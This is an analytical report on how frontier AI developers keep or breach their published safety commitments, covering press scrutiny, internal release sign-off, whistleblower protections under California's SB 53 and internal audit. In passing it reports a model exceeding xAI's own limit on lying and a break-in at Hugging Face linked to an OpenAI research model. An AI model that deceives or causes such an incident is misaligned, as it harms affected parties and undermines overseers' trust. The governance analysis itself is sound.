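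On 9 April, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) compared the release with three sets of promises: the White House commitments, a code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed in 2023, and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from Seoul. Google had agreed in all three to report publicly on its models' abilities and limitations. Nolan and Kahn also asked Google whether the British or American government's AI safety institute had tested the model. Google didn't answer, although it had promised in Seoul to explain how governments and other outsiders were involved in assessing its models.

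Google published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, reported that the card was six pages long. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called it "meager" and said the lack of results suggested that Google had not finished its safety tests. He said it was also possible that Google had finished them but now withheld results until a model's full launch. Google called any suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate" and promised one fuller report for each family of models.

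On 28 April, Google replaced the card with a 17-page version that gave results for specific dangers. Google concluded that the model was significantly better at hacking, among other things, but not yet dangerous. The new card mentioned outside testers without naming them. A longer report followed in late June.

### The lawmakers' letter

The matter returned to the news on 29 August, when TIME published the story of an open letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. The campaign group PauseAI UK had organised it, and its volunteers had emailed lawmakers to ask them to sign. The lawmakers called the release "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They asked Google to:

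- treat a model as deployed once the public can use it
- publish a timetable for its safety reports
- say, for every release, which governments and outside groups had tested the model, and when

Press reports put the number of signatories at 60, but PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) lists 63. Only 14 of them sit in the 650-member House of Commons. The others belong to the House of Lords or the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The signature of Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, helped make the letter newsworthy, but none of the signatories could force Google to reply.

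Google said that it was keeping its commitments and that its models go through "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK's AI Security Institute. It then told TIME that the institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the release, which it had not told Fortune in April. Google also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as other outside testers. In the statements quoted by TIME and *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), Google did not agree to any of the three requests.

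The allegations against Google differ in strength. None of the promises that Fortune quoted set a deadline for publishing a report, so it is hard to say the three-week delay breached their wording. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* accepts this in part, claiming only that Google broke the "spirit" of its promise to assess models before deploying them. Giving the model to the British institute late isn't clearly a breach either, because the companies had promised to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". PauseAI's main charge is that Google broke its promise to explain how governments were involved. This charge is the most convincing, because reporters had asked Google directly in April and Google had the answer.

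It's hard to say how much the coverage achieved. Before either TechCrunch or Fortune published a story, Google had told Fortune that a card was coming, so it might have released the April card anyway. Google's disclosure of the testers' names is better evidence that pressure worked, because Google gave the names only when a magazine was about to report that dozens of lawmakers had accused it of hiding them.

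### What developers did after the coverage

Nine cases are enough to show some differences in how developers react, though not how common each reaction is.

| Case | Date of release or conduct | Who found the mismatch | Time to first major report | What the developer then did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements | From 2019 | Vox, from sources and leaked documents | About 5 years | Dropped the terms 6 days after the first story |
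| OpenAI's Deep Research, no report at launch | February 2025 | Visible to anyone | Under 10 weeks | Had already published a report, 22 days after release |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no model card at launch | 25 March 2025 | Visible to anyone | 9 days | Published a short card after 22 days and a fuller one after 34 |
| GPT-4.1, no safety report | April 2025 | OpenAI announced it | A few days | Declined to publish one, saying the model was "not a frontier model" |
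| Grok 4, no safety report at launch | July 2025 | Visible to anyone | Under 2 months | Had published none by late August, according to TIME |
| Grok Code Fast 1, above xAI's limit on lying | August 2025 | AI Lab Watch | About a month | Said the limit didn't apply to a coding model |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, disputed safeguards | 5 February 2026 | The Midas Project | 5 days | Denied a breach |
| Claude Mythos Preview, late risk discussion | Before 7 April 2026 | A writer on LessWrong | No major report known | Does not appear to have replied |
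| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | Hugging Face | 8 days until OpenAI named its models | Stopped using the research model and began rewriting its framework |

Journalists made the original discovery in only one of these cases, the exit agreements. In the others, they reported something that anyone could see or that a watchdog group, another company or the developer itself had pointed out. They still contributed by getting answers that outsiders would have struggled to find in published documents, such as xAI's defence of Grok Code Fast 1 and Google's list of testers.

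Developers mostly made corrections that took little effort, such as publishing a document or deleting a clause. When a developer could argue that its promise didn't cover a model, it did so and kept selling the model. None of the corrections in the table withdrew a model from customers. OpenAI did make real sacrifices after the Hugging Face break-in, but it was responding to a crime with a victim, not just to critics who had read its policy closely.

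The break-in also drew lawmakers' attention, which a dispute over wording had not. In a published letter, a UK parliamentary committee asked the government what reporting rules applied to such incidents and whether developers' voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Such questions could lead to a law, but they don't establish whether OpenAI broke a particular clause, which is the question watchdog groups had been trying to raise.

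### When the coverage is wrong or unclear

Only accurate coverage helps readers judge a developer. In the game-theoretic models, customers who follow unreliable reports don't reward safe developers at all. Real stories are usually more accurate than chance, but reporters have to summarise disputed clauses quickly, and small changes of emphasis can mislead readers.

Fortune published its story on GPT-5.3-Codex on 10 February 2026 and revised it the same day. According to a note at the end of the story, Fortune changed the headline to make clear that OpenAI disputed the allegation and moved OpenAI's denial higher up. It also clarified that OpenAI had meant its note in the system card to explain wording that OpenAI considered ambiguous. The basic facts did not change, and the story still opened with the claim that OpenAI "may have violated" the law. But someone who read only the original headline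 could have missed that OpenAI denied the allegation. The Information used a blunter headline for its story on Grok Code Fast 1, which said that xAI "broke its safety policy".

Other errors come from condensing. In April 2025, Kahn and Nolan reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model that posed a "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one. They left out the conditions that limit OpenAI's competitor clause, which made the clause seem looser than it is.

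Reporters have also got basic facts wrong. In August 2025, both TIME and Fortune wrote that Google signed its Seoul commitments in February 2024. The summit took place in May, as Fortune had reported in April. TIME said Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was eight pages long, while Fortune said it was six. These errors don't affect the case against Google, but a developer can use them to dismiss a story.

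### More releases than anyone can read

Developers release models faster than outsiders can check them. In 2026, Google released four of its smaller Gemini Flash models in 106 days, according to Shao (2026), or roughly one a month from a single product line. News also tends to arrive in clusters. Kahn and Nolan's story of 17 April 2025 covered Google's late model card, Meta's thin one for Llama 4, OpenAI's decision not to publish a report for GPT-4.1, OpenAI's release of two other models and its new Preparedness Framework. The story gave the framework two paragraphs at the end, although it changed what OpenAI promised for every later model.

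The documents that developers publish with their models vary greatly in length. Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was a few pages long, while Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, released a month later, was about 120. Critics can check little in a short card, but a long one takes time to read, and they may miss an important admission in it. If twelve developers each made five major releases a year and published 100 pages with each, a watchdog group would have to read 6,000 pages a year, or about 25 every working day, and then compare them with the developers' policies.

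Very few people do this work. Zach Stein-Perlman started AI Lab Watch alone and without funding. In 2025, he also launched a site that examined how developers test their models for dangerous abilities. On AI Lab Watch, he described it as "approximately the only analysis" of such tests that he knew of. By September of that year, he had stopped maintaining AI Lab Watch and wrote that he might return to it or hand it to someone else. A later forum profile lists the site as past work and research into where to donate money as his current work.

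The Information published AI Lab Watch's finding about xAI at the end of that month. The group that found one of the clearest mismatches on record was one person, who was giving up the group's main project as the story came out. The Midas Project still tracks changes to developers' policies, and the Future of Life Institute still grades companies, though it doesn't check each release.

Critics have so little capacity that they have to choose their targets, and they don't always choose by how serious the breach is. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that his group was also concerned about apparent violations by other companies, but focused on Google because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. That made sense for a group appealing to British lawmakers, but as a result xAI, which had published no report on Grok 4, got only a sentence or two in a story about Google.

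### Paywalls, launch days and licensing deals

Most readers can miss a finding even after a reporter covers it. Non-subscribers can read only the first few paragraphs of The Information's story on xAI, which include the allegation and a quotation from Stein-Perlman. A paywall matters less if the subscribers include the investors, lawmakers and staff who could pressure the company, but it matters more for customers, who would have to hear about the story second-hand.

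Timing can also favour the developer. On launch day, a reporter has the company's announcement and benchmark results, but nobody outside the company has had time to compare the model with the safety policy. Nine days passed between Google's announcement of Gemini 2.5 Pro and TechCrunch's report on the missing model card, and five between the launch of GPT-5.3-Codex and Fortune's story. By then, many customers would already have tried each model. Critics could list the clauses that the next model will have to satisfy before it comes out, which would reduce this delay.

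Some news organisations also do business with the companies they cover. On 29 May 2024, a week after Vox published the leaked exit documents, its parent company, Vox Media, announced a deal to license its content to OpenAI. TIME signed one that June. *The New York Times*, which is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, is among the publishers with the opposite conflict. None of this shows that money has changed a story. Vox's reporting evidently didn't prevent the deal, and in a 2025 story about Google, TIME also criticised OpenAI for publishing its report on Deep Research late. It would be harder to detect an editor's decision not to pursue a story.

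### Whether the press deters misconduct elsewhere

Researchers who study other industries have larger samples and better measures of misconduct. *The Press as a Watchdog for Accounting Fraud* (Gregory Miller, 2006) examined 263 companies that faced enforcement action by the US Securities and Exchange Commission over their accounts. In 75 cases (29%), the press had published signs of trouble before the company or the regulator did. Many articles repeated allegations from analysts, auditors or lawsuits. Only articles based on reporters' own analysis moved share prices. The press also favoured frauds that were cheap to investigate and interesting to many readers.

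Miller's 29% figure can't be applied to AI, because he started with frauds that a regulator had pursued, and no similar list of broken safety commitments exists. But his finding about where stories come from fits the AI cases well. Journalists covering AI also mostly report what specialists have found, and they prefer mismatches that are easy to explain, such as a missing document rather than a safeguard that may or may not depend on long-range autonomy.

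In *When the Local Newspaper Leaves Town*, Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (2022) tested whether companies behave worse when fewer reporters are watching. They compared listed companies' local facilities before and after a nearby newspaper closed, using facilities in places that kept their papers as a control group. After a closure, violations rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15%. A failing local economy could both close a newspaper and lead to violations, but the researchers found that economic conditions did not explain the result.

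This is good evidence that press scrutiny can deter misconduct, but the size of the effect would probably be different for AI developers. A local paper may be the only one that covers a particular factory, while dozens of outlets cover OpenAI, so losing one would change little. Specialists like Stein-Perlman are a better comparison, because few others were doing their work. If he stops reading evaluation reports, a developer may have nobody checking its claims even though it is in the news every day. The local facilities also answered to regulators who could inspect and fine them, so a newspaper story could prompt an inspection. In most of the AI cases in the table, no regulator had that power.

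### Whether companies benefit from distraction

Companies sometimes release bad news when they expect few people to notice. *Investor Inattention and Friday Earnings Announcements* (DellaVigna and Pollet, 2009) compared how share prices reacted to profit announcements on Fridays and on other weekdays. The immediate reaction was 15% weaker on Fridays and the delayed reaction, over the following weeks, was 70% stronger, which suggests that investors missed some of the news at first and caught up later. Trading volume around Friday announcements was also 8% lower.

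The result is open to dispute because companies choose when to announce. Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko (2016) argued in *Are Friday Announcements Special?* that companies that announce on Fridays also get weaker reactions on other days. When the researchers accounted for this, the Friday effect disappeared.

Even if the effect is real, the day of the week is unlikely to protect a large AI developer. Vox published its first story on OpenAI's exit agreements on a Friday, and Altman was apologising by Saturday afternoon. The broader idea that busy people catch up late is more plausible. A developer that weakens its policy in a week of major launches may attract little notice at the time. An investor who reads about poor profits a month late can still sell, but catching up late helps less with safety commitments because a customer who learns that a model lacked a safeguard for a month can't undo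 the risk.

Companies can choose to act when shareholders are distracted, so Kempf, Manconi and Spalt (2017) studied distractions that companies didn't cause. In *Distracted Shareholders and Corporate Actions*, they identified times when a company's large shareholders had also invested in unrelated industries where something dramatic was happening. For example, a fund that owns shares in a retailer and several banks will pay less attention to the retailer during a banking crisis. Companies with distracted shareholders were more likely to make acquisitions that destroyed value and to give executives share options at suspiciously favourable times, and less likely to dismiss a chief executive who performed badly.

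This result depends on shareholders who monitor managers and want a higher share price, which researchers can measure. Investors in an AI developer may gain if it releases a model early, so an attentive investor won't necessarily press it to keep a safety promise. A backer with billions of dollars in one AI company is also harder to distract than a fund with small stakes in hundreds. The mechanism fits lawmakers and reporters better, because they have many other subjects to follow. A crisis at one developer, such as the Hugging Face break-in, could leave them with less time for a less prominent breach of a safety commitment at another.

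### A voluntary code with no penalties

The closest parallel to safety frameworks is Responsible Care, a code that the American chemical industry's trade association adopted after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Members promised to improve their safety and environmental performance, but at first the association had no outside inspections and no real penalties for members that fell short.

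*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program between 1987 and 1996. Companies that polluted more than others in the same type of business were more likely to join. Members then improved no faster than non-members, and the evidence suggested they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that a voluntary code is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because some companies will enjoy the reputation of membership without doing what the code requires.

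AI developers also have an incentive to neglect their commitments, but they are less able to do so unnoticed. Few people could name a chemical company that had joined Responsible Care, let alone one that was neglecting it. Reporters name OpenAI, Google or xAI in the headline, so a developer bears more of the damage from its own breach. Almost every leading Western developer has also published a safety framework, which leaves few comparable companies without one. Researchers therefore can't repeat the chemical study's comparison between companies that made promises and companies that didn't.

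They would also lack data on whether each AI developer ran the tests it had promised or kept its filters switched on, because no register records this. American factories, by contrast, had to report their toxic emissions to a public register whether or not they had joined the code, and King and Lenox used those reports to check what members did rather than rely on their promises.

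## Inside the developer: who can stop a release

Some of an AI developer's staff know whether it ran the tests it promised, although no public register records this. Their knowledge affects a release only if it reaches someone who has the power to stop the release and is willing to use it.

### Who signs off

At OpenAI, staff test the model, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides. The people who have studied the risk most closely can therefore recommend a delay but can't impose one. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' ability to override the group. That change might achieve little by itself, because the same leaders appoint the group's members and could replace any who blocked too many launches.

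The board's Safety and Security Committee has more formal power. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed to conditions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The conditions make the committee part of the board of the nonprofit that controls the company, and allow it to require extra safeguards or halt a release even if the model meets the company's own thresholds. The committee's chair, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, doesn't sit on the company's board but can observe its meetings. At the time of the restructuring, though, the nonprofit's and the company's boards had almost all the same members. Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee could ask for a release to be delayed, but declined to say whether it had ever stopped one.

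At Anthropic, an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer shares responsibility for release decisions. Under version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which applied until February 2026, the officer and the chief executive jointly decided whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough. They had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead, but the policy did not explicitly give either body a veto. Anthropic kept the position when it rewrote the policy, and the Future of Life Institute's experts credited the company for having one.

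In 2024, Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist and one of its founders. A founder can stop a launch more easily than a compliance manager could, but he also has more to gain from the company's success. The trust is meant to counterbalance this. Its members have no financial stake in Anthropic, and it can elect a majority of the directors. It can't cancel a release itself, so it would have to persuade directors or eventually replace them, which would probably take longer than a launch. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without its members' consent.

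Google DeepMind's arrangements are the hardest to trace. Its framework once named the councils that oversaw decisions but now mentions only an "appropriate governance function". The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body inside the company can halt a release independently of its executives. Google DeepMind may have such a body without describing it publicly, although it did answer the institute's survey.

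| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who advises on the risk | Safety Advisory Group | Internal teams, sometimes with outside reviewers | Unnamed "governance function" |
| Who decides | Chief executive or someone he designates | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, under version 2.2 | Unclear |
| Who above them can intervene | Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release | Board, most of whose members the trust can elect | Unclear |
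| Main weakness | Leaders can overrule their advisers | Both decision-makers are executives | Outsiders can't tell who is responsible |

The gaps are wider at some other developers. The institute's experts found that Meta's framework gives its board no power over releases, and that xAI's framework names neither a decision-maker nor a body to advise or check one.

These structures also deal mainly with planned launches. A board committee that meets occasionally can't decide whether to stop a test after an alert, a decision OpenAI's on-call staff had to make during the ExploitGym run in June 2026. Someone on duty needs the authority to stop a test, and needs to know that nobody will punish them for a false alarm.

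### How a policy comes apart from practice

Sociologists use the term decoupling for a gap between an organisation's formal policy and what its members do. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a head teacher who introduces a policy to improve teaching but is rarely in the classroom to see whether teachers follow it. The policy can still make the school look well run to parents and officials.

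Decoupling can mean that staff don't follow the policy, for example if Larkfield, the invented developer, requires a misuse filter and the launch team leaves it off. It can also mean that staff follow the policy but it doesn't achieve its purpose. Larkfield might run every required test and publish every result, but the tests might be too easy to reveal a dangerous ability.

Ali and colleagues cite research by Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell suggesting that the second form has become more common because outsiders now treat an ignored policy as a moral failure. That form is also more likely when results are hard to measure. Both conditions apply to safety frameworks, since critics quickly notice when a system card is missing but can rarely tell whether the tests in a published one were any good.

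Either form can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Interviews with people who work on AI products suggest several ordinary ways it happens.

### Staff who can only persuade

Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former staff responsible for AI ethics at technology companies. They also spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and online seminars. The interviewees generally found their colleagues friendly and willing to help, but lacked the authority to require a change before launch and the budget to pay for one.

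They relied on persuasion instead. One, whom the researchers call Dave, asked around about whose opinion mattered most on a team, then made sure that person attended his presentation. Another, Kate, avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams build a better product. This approach works when the safer product is also the better one, but it is less useful for a safeguard that delays a launch or makes a model refuse requests from paying customers.

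Because so much depended on personal relationships, a problem that one team fixed could go unaddressed on another. Ethics workers sometimes stopped dealing with teams that showed no interest, even though those teams may have needed scrutiny the most.

People who objected could also put themselves at risk. One interviewee, Dave, left a company where he had started the work on AI ethics, partly because he expected to have to become a whistleblower if a problem surfaced near a launch, and saw "no protections in place for me". Several interviewees thought that women and people from ethnic minorities faced greater risks, although these groups were often the most committed to the work. Four of the 25 interviewees refused to be recorded.

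The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many declined, some because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. The staff most afraid of retaliation may therefore be missing from the sample. But frustrated employees may have been more eager to talk than those whose companies listened to them.

### Launch dates and promotions

The people Ali and colleagues interviewed said that teams often consulted them late, after training a model but before releasing it. By then, a serious objection meant missing a deadline. Several had found that teams accepted similar advice more readily at the design stage, when it could shape the product without delaying it.

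Companies also measured product teams' goals, such as revenue or monthly users, much more precisely than harm. A doctoral student called James had interned on proposals to slow down parts of a social platform. His team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving the platform alone than by making the change, and he never saw strong enough evidence to show this. When safety staff have to prove harm to delay a launch, the launch tends to go ahead if the evidence is uncertain. A safety framework can reverse that burden of proof. Under its framework, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that the model was that capable.

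Promotions put similar pressure on individuals. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2026) quotes Jae, a product manager, as saying that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". Product managers coordinate the people who build a product and prepare it for release, so rewarding them mainly for launches gives them a personal reason to resist delays.

### Everyone thinks someone else has checked

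Ethics workers in the earlier study saw product managers as the people with the power to decide. Smith and colleagues asked product managers themselves, in 25 interviews and a survey of 303 people in product-related jobs. The managers saw themselves as "guardrails" who uphold standards set by senior leaders, not as "gatekeepers" with independent authority.

Some interviewees assumed that another team had already dealt with the risks. One, Peter, said that so many teams were involved before a launch that he trusted his colleagues to have approved the tool as responsible. If Larkfield's engineers expect the safety team to raise problems, the safety team expects the product manager to act on them, and the product manager expects executives to set the limits, they can all do their jobs conscientiously without anyone deciding whether the model is safe enough.

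In the survey, 77% of respondents said a lack of clarity about what responsible use meant was a problem for them or their team. That figure needs some caution because 27% ticked "none" in the same list of problems, so at least a few people must have ticked both. About 80% had taken at least one precaution, but mostly ones a person could take alone. Almost half had considered and protected people's privacy, while only 14% had done adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave.

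Respondents were more likely to report each kind of precaution if their leaders were committed to responsible AI or their organisation had written principles or policies. The largest association was between having a policy on generative AI and doing adversarial testing, with an odds ratio of 14.4. Smith and colleagues describe such testing as up to 14 times more likely, which overstates the difference in likelihood. If 5% of people without a policy did this testing, an odds ratio of 14.4 would mean that about 43% of people with a policy did it, which is nearly nine times the share. The association doesn't prove that the policy caused the testing, because a company that already cares about safety may be more likely to have both.

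Clear incentives were associated with audits and adversarial testing, but had no statistically significant association with protecting privacy or documenting how a system works. This fits the pattern in the interviews. An employee doesn't need permission to check what data a team sends to a chatbot, but does need a manager's support to delay a launch or pay for an audit.

### Information that doesn't reach the top

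Frequent reorganisations made it harder for the people Ali and colleagues interviewed to learn what others had tried, and broke up the relationships they depended on. One interviewee, James, had three managers in three months. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible or ethical AI team at their company. The check was informal and the group very small, but product managers are unlikely to consult a team they don't know exists.

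Senior managers may also hear about so few problems that they conclude there are none. A director whom the researchers call Siva said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team, and that ethical issues rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. Yet academics had repeatedly criticised racial bias in the algorithms used by his part of the company.

An internal team at OpenAI saw warning signs in May 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in, but the leaders responsible for incident response still hadn't heard about them by early July. At Anthropic, even a careful executive who relied on the February 2026 Risk Report would have misjudged the risk, because the report did not account for the contractor platforms.

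### What 161 studies add

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies conducted with people who work on AI in industry. More than 120 of the studies reported that companies often gave responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. Staff doing this work lacked time, money and colleagues, and leaders resisted their proposals when these would cost money or delay a launch.

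The review also found improvement. Before 2022, staff often tested for unfair results only after a public complaint, or because one person took an interest. Later studies more often described set procedures, specialist jobs and internal policies. At some companies, managers had begun to judge employees partly on whether they documented their systems. Decoupling can therefore shrink when a company gives people the time and a reason to follow its policy.

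Developers can also adopt new procedures instead of changing what they do. Deng and colleagues warn of this "symbolic compliance" and compare it with how American employers responded to anti-discrimination law. Employers set up personnel procedures that courts came to accept as evidence of good conduct, even when the procedures barely changed how employers treated people. Internal review boards for AI carry the same risk. The review found that such boards were rare and often lacked clear authority.

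The count of 120 studies reflects how often researchers heard this complaint and doesn't measure what share of companies neglect safety. Most of the studies relied on interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only three observed people at work, a method called contextual inquiry. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft, which develops AI, but the findings aren't especially flattering to large companies.

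### Do the findings apply to frontier developers?

Very few participants in this research seem to have worked at the companies that build the most capable models. Ali and colleagues did not name their participants' employers, but the smallest had about 6,000 staff, far more than OpenAI or Anthropic had at the time of the interviews. Smith and colleagues surveyed people in industries from manufacturing to retail, many of whom used AI tools but did not build them. Deng and colleagues included studies published up to August 2025, mostly about older kinds of AI, and they call for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind.

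Frontier developers have some advantages over the companies in these studies. In those companies, engineers often asked ethics workers what score they had to reach, and got no clear answer because nobody had defined fairness precisely. A safety framework at least tries to set a threshold, and it sets out what must happen if it is reached. The framework's supporters inside the company can also point to a public promise. Holden Karnofsky says that Anthropic's promise helped it build its defences against jailbreaks.

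Other differences make the problem worse. A frontier developer may release a major model every few months in a race with close competitors, so a delay can hurt it more. Many of its employees own a stake in the company and may lose money if a launch goes badly or comes late. The researchers' findings are best treated as a list of things to check at a frontier developer, since they can't show how common each problem is there.

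### What former OpenAI directors have said

Helen Toner was one of the OpenAI directors who removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. The company reinstated him within days. In May 2024, she said on a podcast that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She also said that on several occasions Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes.

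*The Wall Street Journal* published a more detailed account by Keach Hagey in March 2025. According to Hagey, Altman told the board that a joint safety board run with Microsoft had approved three controversial additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the safety board had approved only one.

Altman said he strongly disagreed with Toner's recollection. Bret Taylor, who became OpenAI's chairman after the dispute, replied that an outside law firm had reviewed Altman's removal and concluded that concerns about product safety were not the reason for it. Taylor addressed the directors' reasons but not whether a product had skipped its review. OpenAI has not published the law firm's full report, so outsiders can't check what the firm found about the approvals.

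Toner had a direct interest in defending the board's decision, as Altman did in defending his conduct. The events also predate OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, so they aren't evidence that it broke that policy. If Hagey's account is accurate, though, the directors depended on the chief executive to tell them whether the safety review had taken place, and discovered the gap only because one of them asked for documents. The board committee can now halt a release, but that power is of little use if its members don't know whether the safety review took place.

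### Reporting a problem from inside

An employee who can't stop a release can still report it. By June 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic had published a whistleblowing policy, according to the Future of Life Institute, though Google DeepMind and Meta had shared some details of theirs. The best policies allow anonymous reports and cover breaches of the safety framework. Even the companies with these policies scored at or near zero on how they would investigate a report and check that the reporting system worked.

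The institute's experts also thought that several companies' conduct didn't match their policies. They cited Meta's enforcement of an agreement not to criticise the company and complaints of retaliation at Google DeepMind. Under OpenAI's former exit terms, departing staff risked losing their equity, which shows why employees may doubt a written promise of protection. Margaret Mitchell, who used to co-lead Google's ethical AI team, told a US Senate hearing in 2024 that for a whistleblower "it's you and you alone against a company making a ton of money", the San Francisco Public Press reported.

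California's SB 53 gives some of these employees legal protection. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that what an employee can safely report depends on their job and on whether the company has broken the law. Because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks, a large developer that violates its framework also breaks the law. The table applies this to Larkfield, assuming it is large enough for the law to cover.

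| Who reports to the state attorney general | What they report | Protected from retaliation? |
|---|---|---|
| Any employee | A filter that the framework requires is off | Yes, if they have reasonable cause to believe it |
| An employee who manages the risk of critical safety incidents | Larkfield has followed its framework, but the model could help someone make a biological weapon | Yes, if the danger is specific and substantial and could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage |
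| An employee in marketing | The same danger | Probably not |
| A contractor | The required filter is off | No, unless a court treats them as an employee |

A developer that promises less in its framework therefore also reduces what most of its staff can safely report. If Larkfield deletes its filter requirement, an ordinary engineer who sees that the filter is off no longer has a breach of the framework to report.

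The law also makes large developers set up an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must update the person who made the report every month and the board every quarter. OpenAI's directors could have learned about the company's message board this way, but only if an employee had recognised it as a serious danger or a breach. A quarterly update might also have come too late, since about two months passed between the first warning signs and the attack.

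Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits SB 53 with requiring secure reporting channels and making companies post notices of employees' rights. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliating, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of the law. An employee can also sue for damages, and the company must then prove that it didn't retaliate. A lawsuit probably deters a large developer more than the fine does.

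The protections cover reports to managers and public authorities, so an employee who goes to a journalist or a watchdog group can't rely on them in the same way. An official who receives a report may keep it confidential, so the public may not learn about the problem. The Institute for Law & AI also doubts that officials could do much with some reports, because the attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger if no law has been broken.

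### The dispute over the late amendments

Earlier versions of the bill protected more people. An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee described protection for employees who reported a "critical risk" or false statements about how a developer managed one. Another analysis for the California Legislature described a version that also covered contractors. The San Francisco Public Press found that some drafts also protected board members and corporate officers.

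Legislators narrowed the bill in late August and early September 2025. A spokesman for its author, Senator Scott Wiener, said the changes followed discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. Wiener said he couldn't recall many of the details, and his office wouldn't identify who had asked for particular changes.

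Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. He said protecting too many people would increase the number who might use the law unfairly, and that companies had a legitimate interest in their trade secrets. Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy objected that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to prove that a risk was large enough. American laws on aviation, railways and motor vehicles protect contractors as well as employees, and don't require a breach of the law or such a high level of harm.

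The Public Press reports that SB 53 protects employees only once harm has occurred, except when they report a predicted catastrophe. The Institute for Law & AI concludes instead that any employee can report a failure to follow the framework, even if no one has been hurt. The Public Press's own comparison of SB 53 with other laws also lists violations of law among the things employees can report. The institute's reading is more convincing because it follows from California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

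The amendments therefore weakened protection for employees who report a danger the framework doesn't mention, but did little to weaken it for those who report a broken safety commitment. The exclusion of contractors also matters a lot, because developers use them to test models and, in Anthropic's case, to rate conversations on the platforms where the filters were off. Outside evaluators have no protection either.

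It's also unclear which companies the law covers. The heavier duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and few companies publish how many operations they used. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI could identify only OpenAI as meeting both tests from public information. An employee at another company might have to work out how much computation went into training a model before knowing whether the law's reporting channel applied.

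### Internal audit and the three lines of defence

Banks and other large companies often divide responsibility for risk into three "lines of defence". Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, has proposed that AI developers do the same. The first line is the teams that build and release a product, who manage its risks day to day. The second is specialists who set standards and challenge the first line's decisions. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board instead of to executives.

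Assigning responsibilities to each line would help most when everyone assumes that someone else has checked. At Larkfield, the launch team would have to confirm that the filter was on, the safety team would have to test it, and an auditor would later check that both teams had done so. If the filter was off, the board would know whom to ask. Assigning responsibilities could also make matters worse if the launch team treated safety as the safety team's job, as some product managers in Smith and colleagues' study already did.

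Internal audit more directly addresses the problem of information not reaching the top. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett argues that auditors could give a board a more accurate picture of the risks and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. An auditor at OpenAI with access to the safety board's records could have told the directors, without being asked, which additions to GPT-4 the safety board had approved. An auditor at Anthropic could have listed every platform that ran the models and checked whether the filters worked on each.

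Auditors usually report on decisions rather than make them, so they can't give safety staff the missing authority to stop a release. A developer needs either someone outside the launch team who can block a release, such as OpenAI's board committee, or a rule that no release can go ahead without the safety team's signature. Either arrangement would need protection from executives who could replace the people involved. Audits would also do little about launch targets unless the board changed what it rewards. Larkfield, for instance, could make a product manager's bonus depend on completing the required tests before launch, though people might then rush the tests to earn it.

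Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows a company down, that executives can gain influence over the auditors, and that auditors may not recognise bad practices. The last problem is serious in AI, where few people understand both auditing and dangerous capabilities. Executives have a harder time influencing an outside compliance review, but an internal auditor is there all year and doesn't have to be invited in by the company.

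Most of the frameworks that SaferAI scored don't promise even this much. The Future of Life Institute's experts found no internal or external audit of Google DeepMind's framework. California's legislators removed from SB 53 a provision for outside audits of whether companies follow their safety plans, so developers covered by the law can still decide whether anyone audits them.

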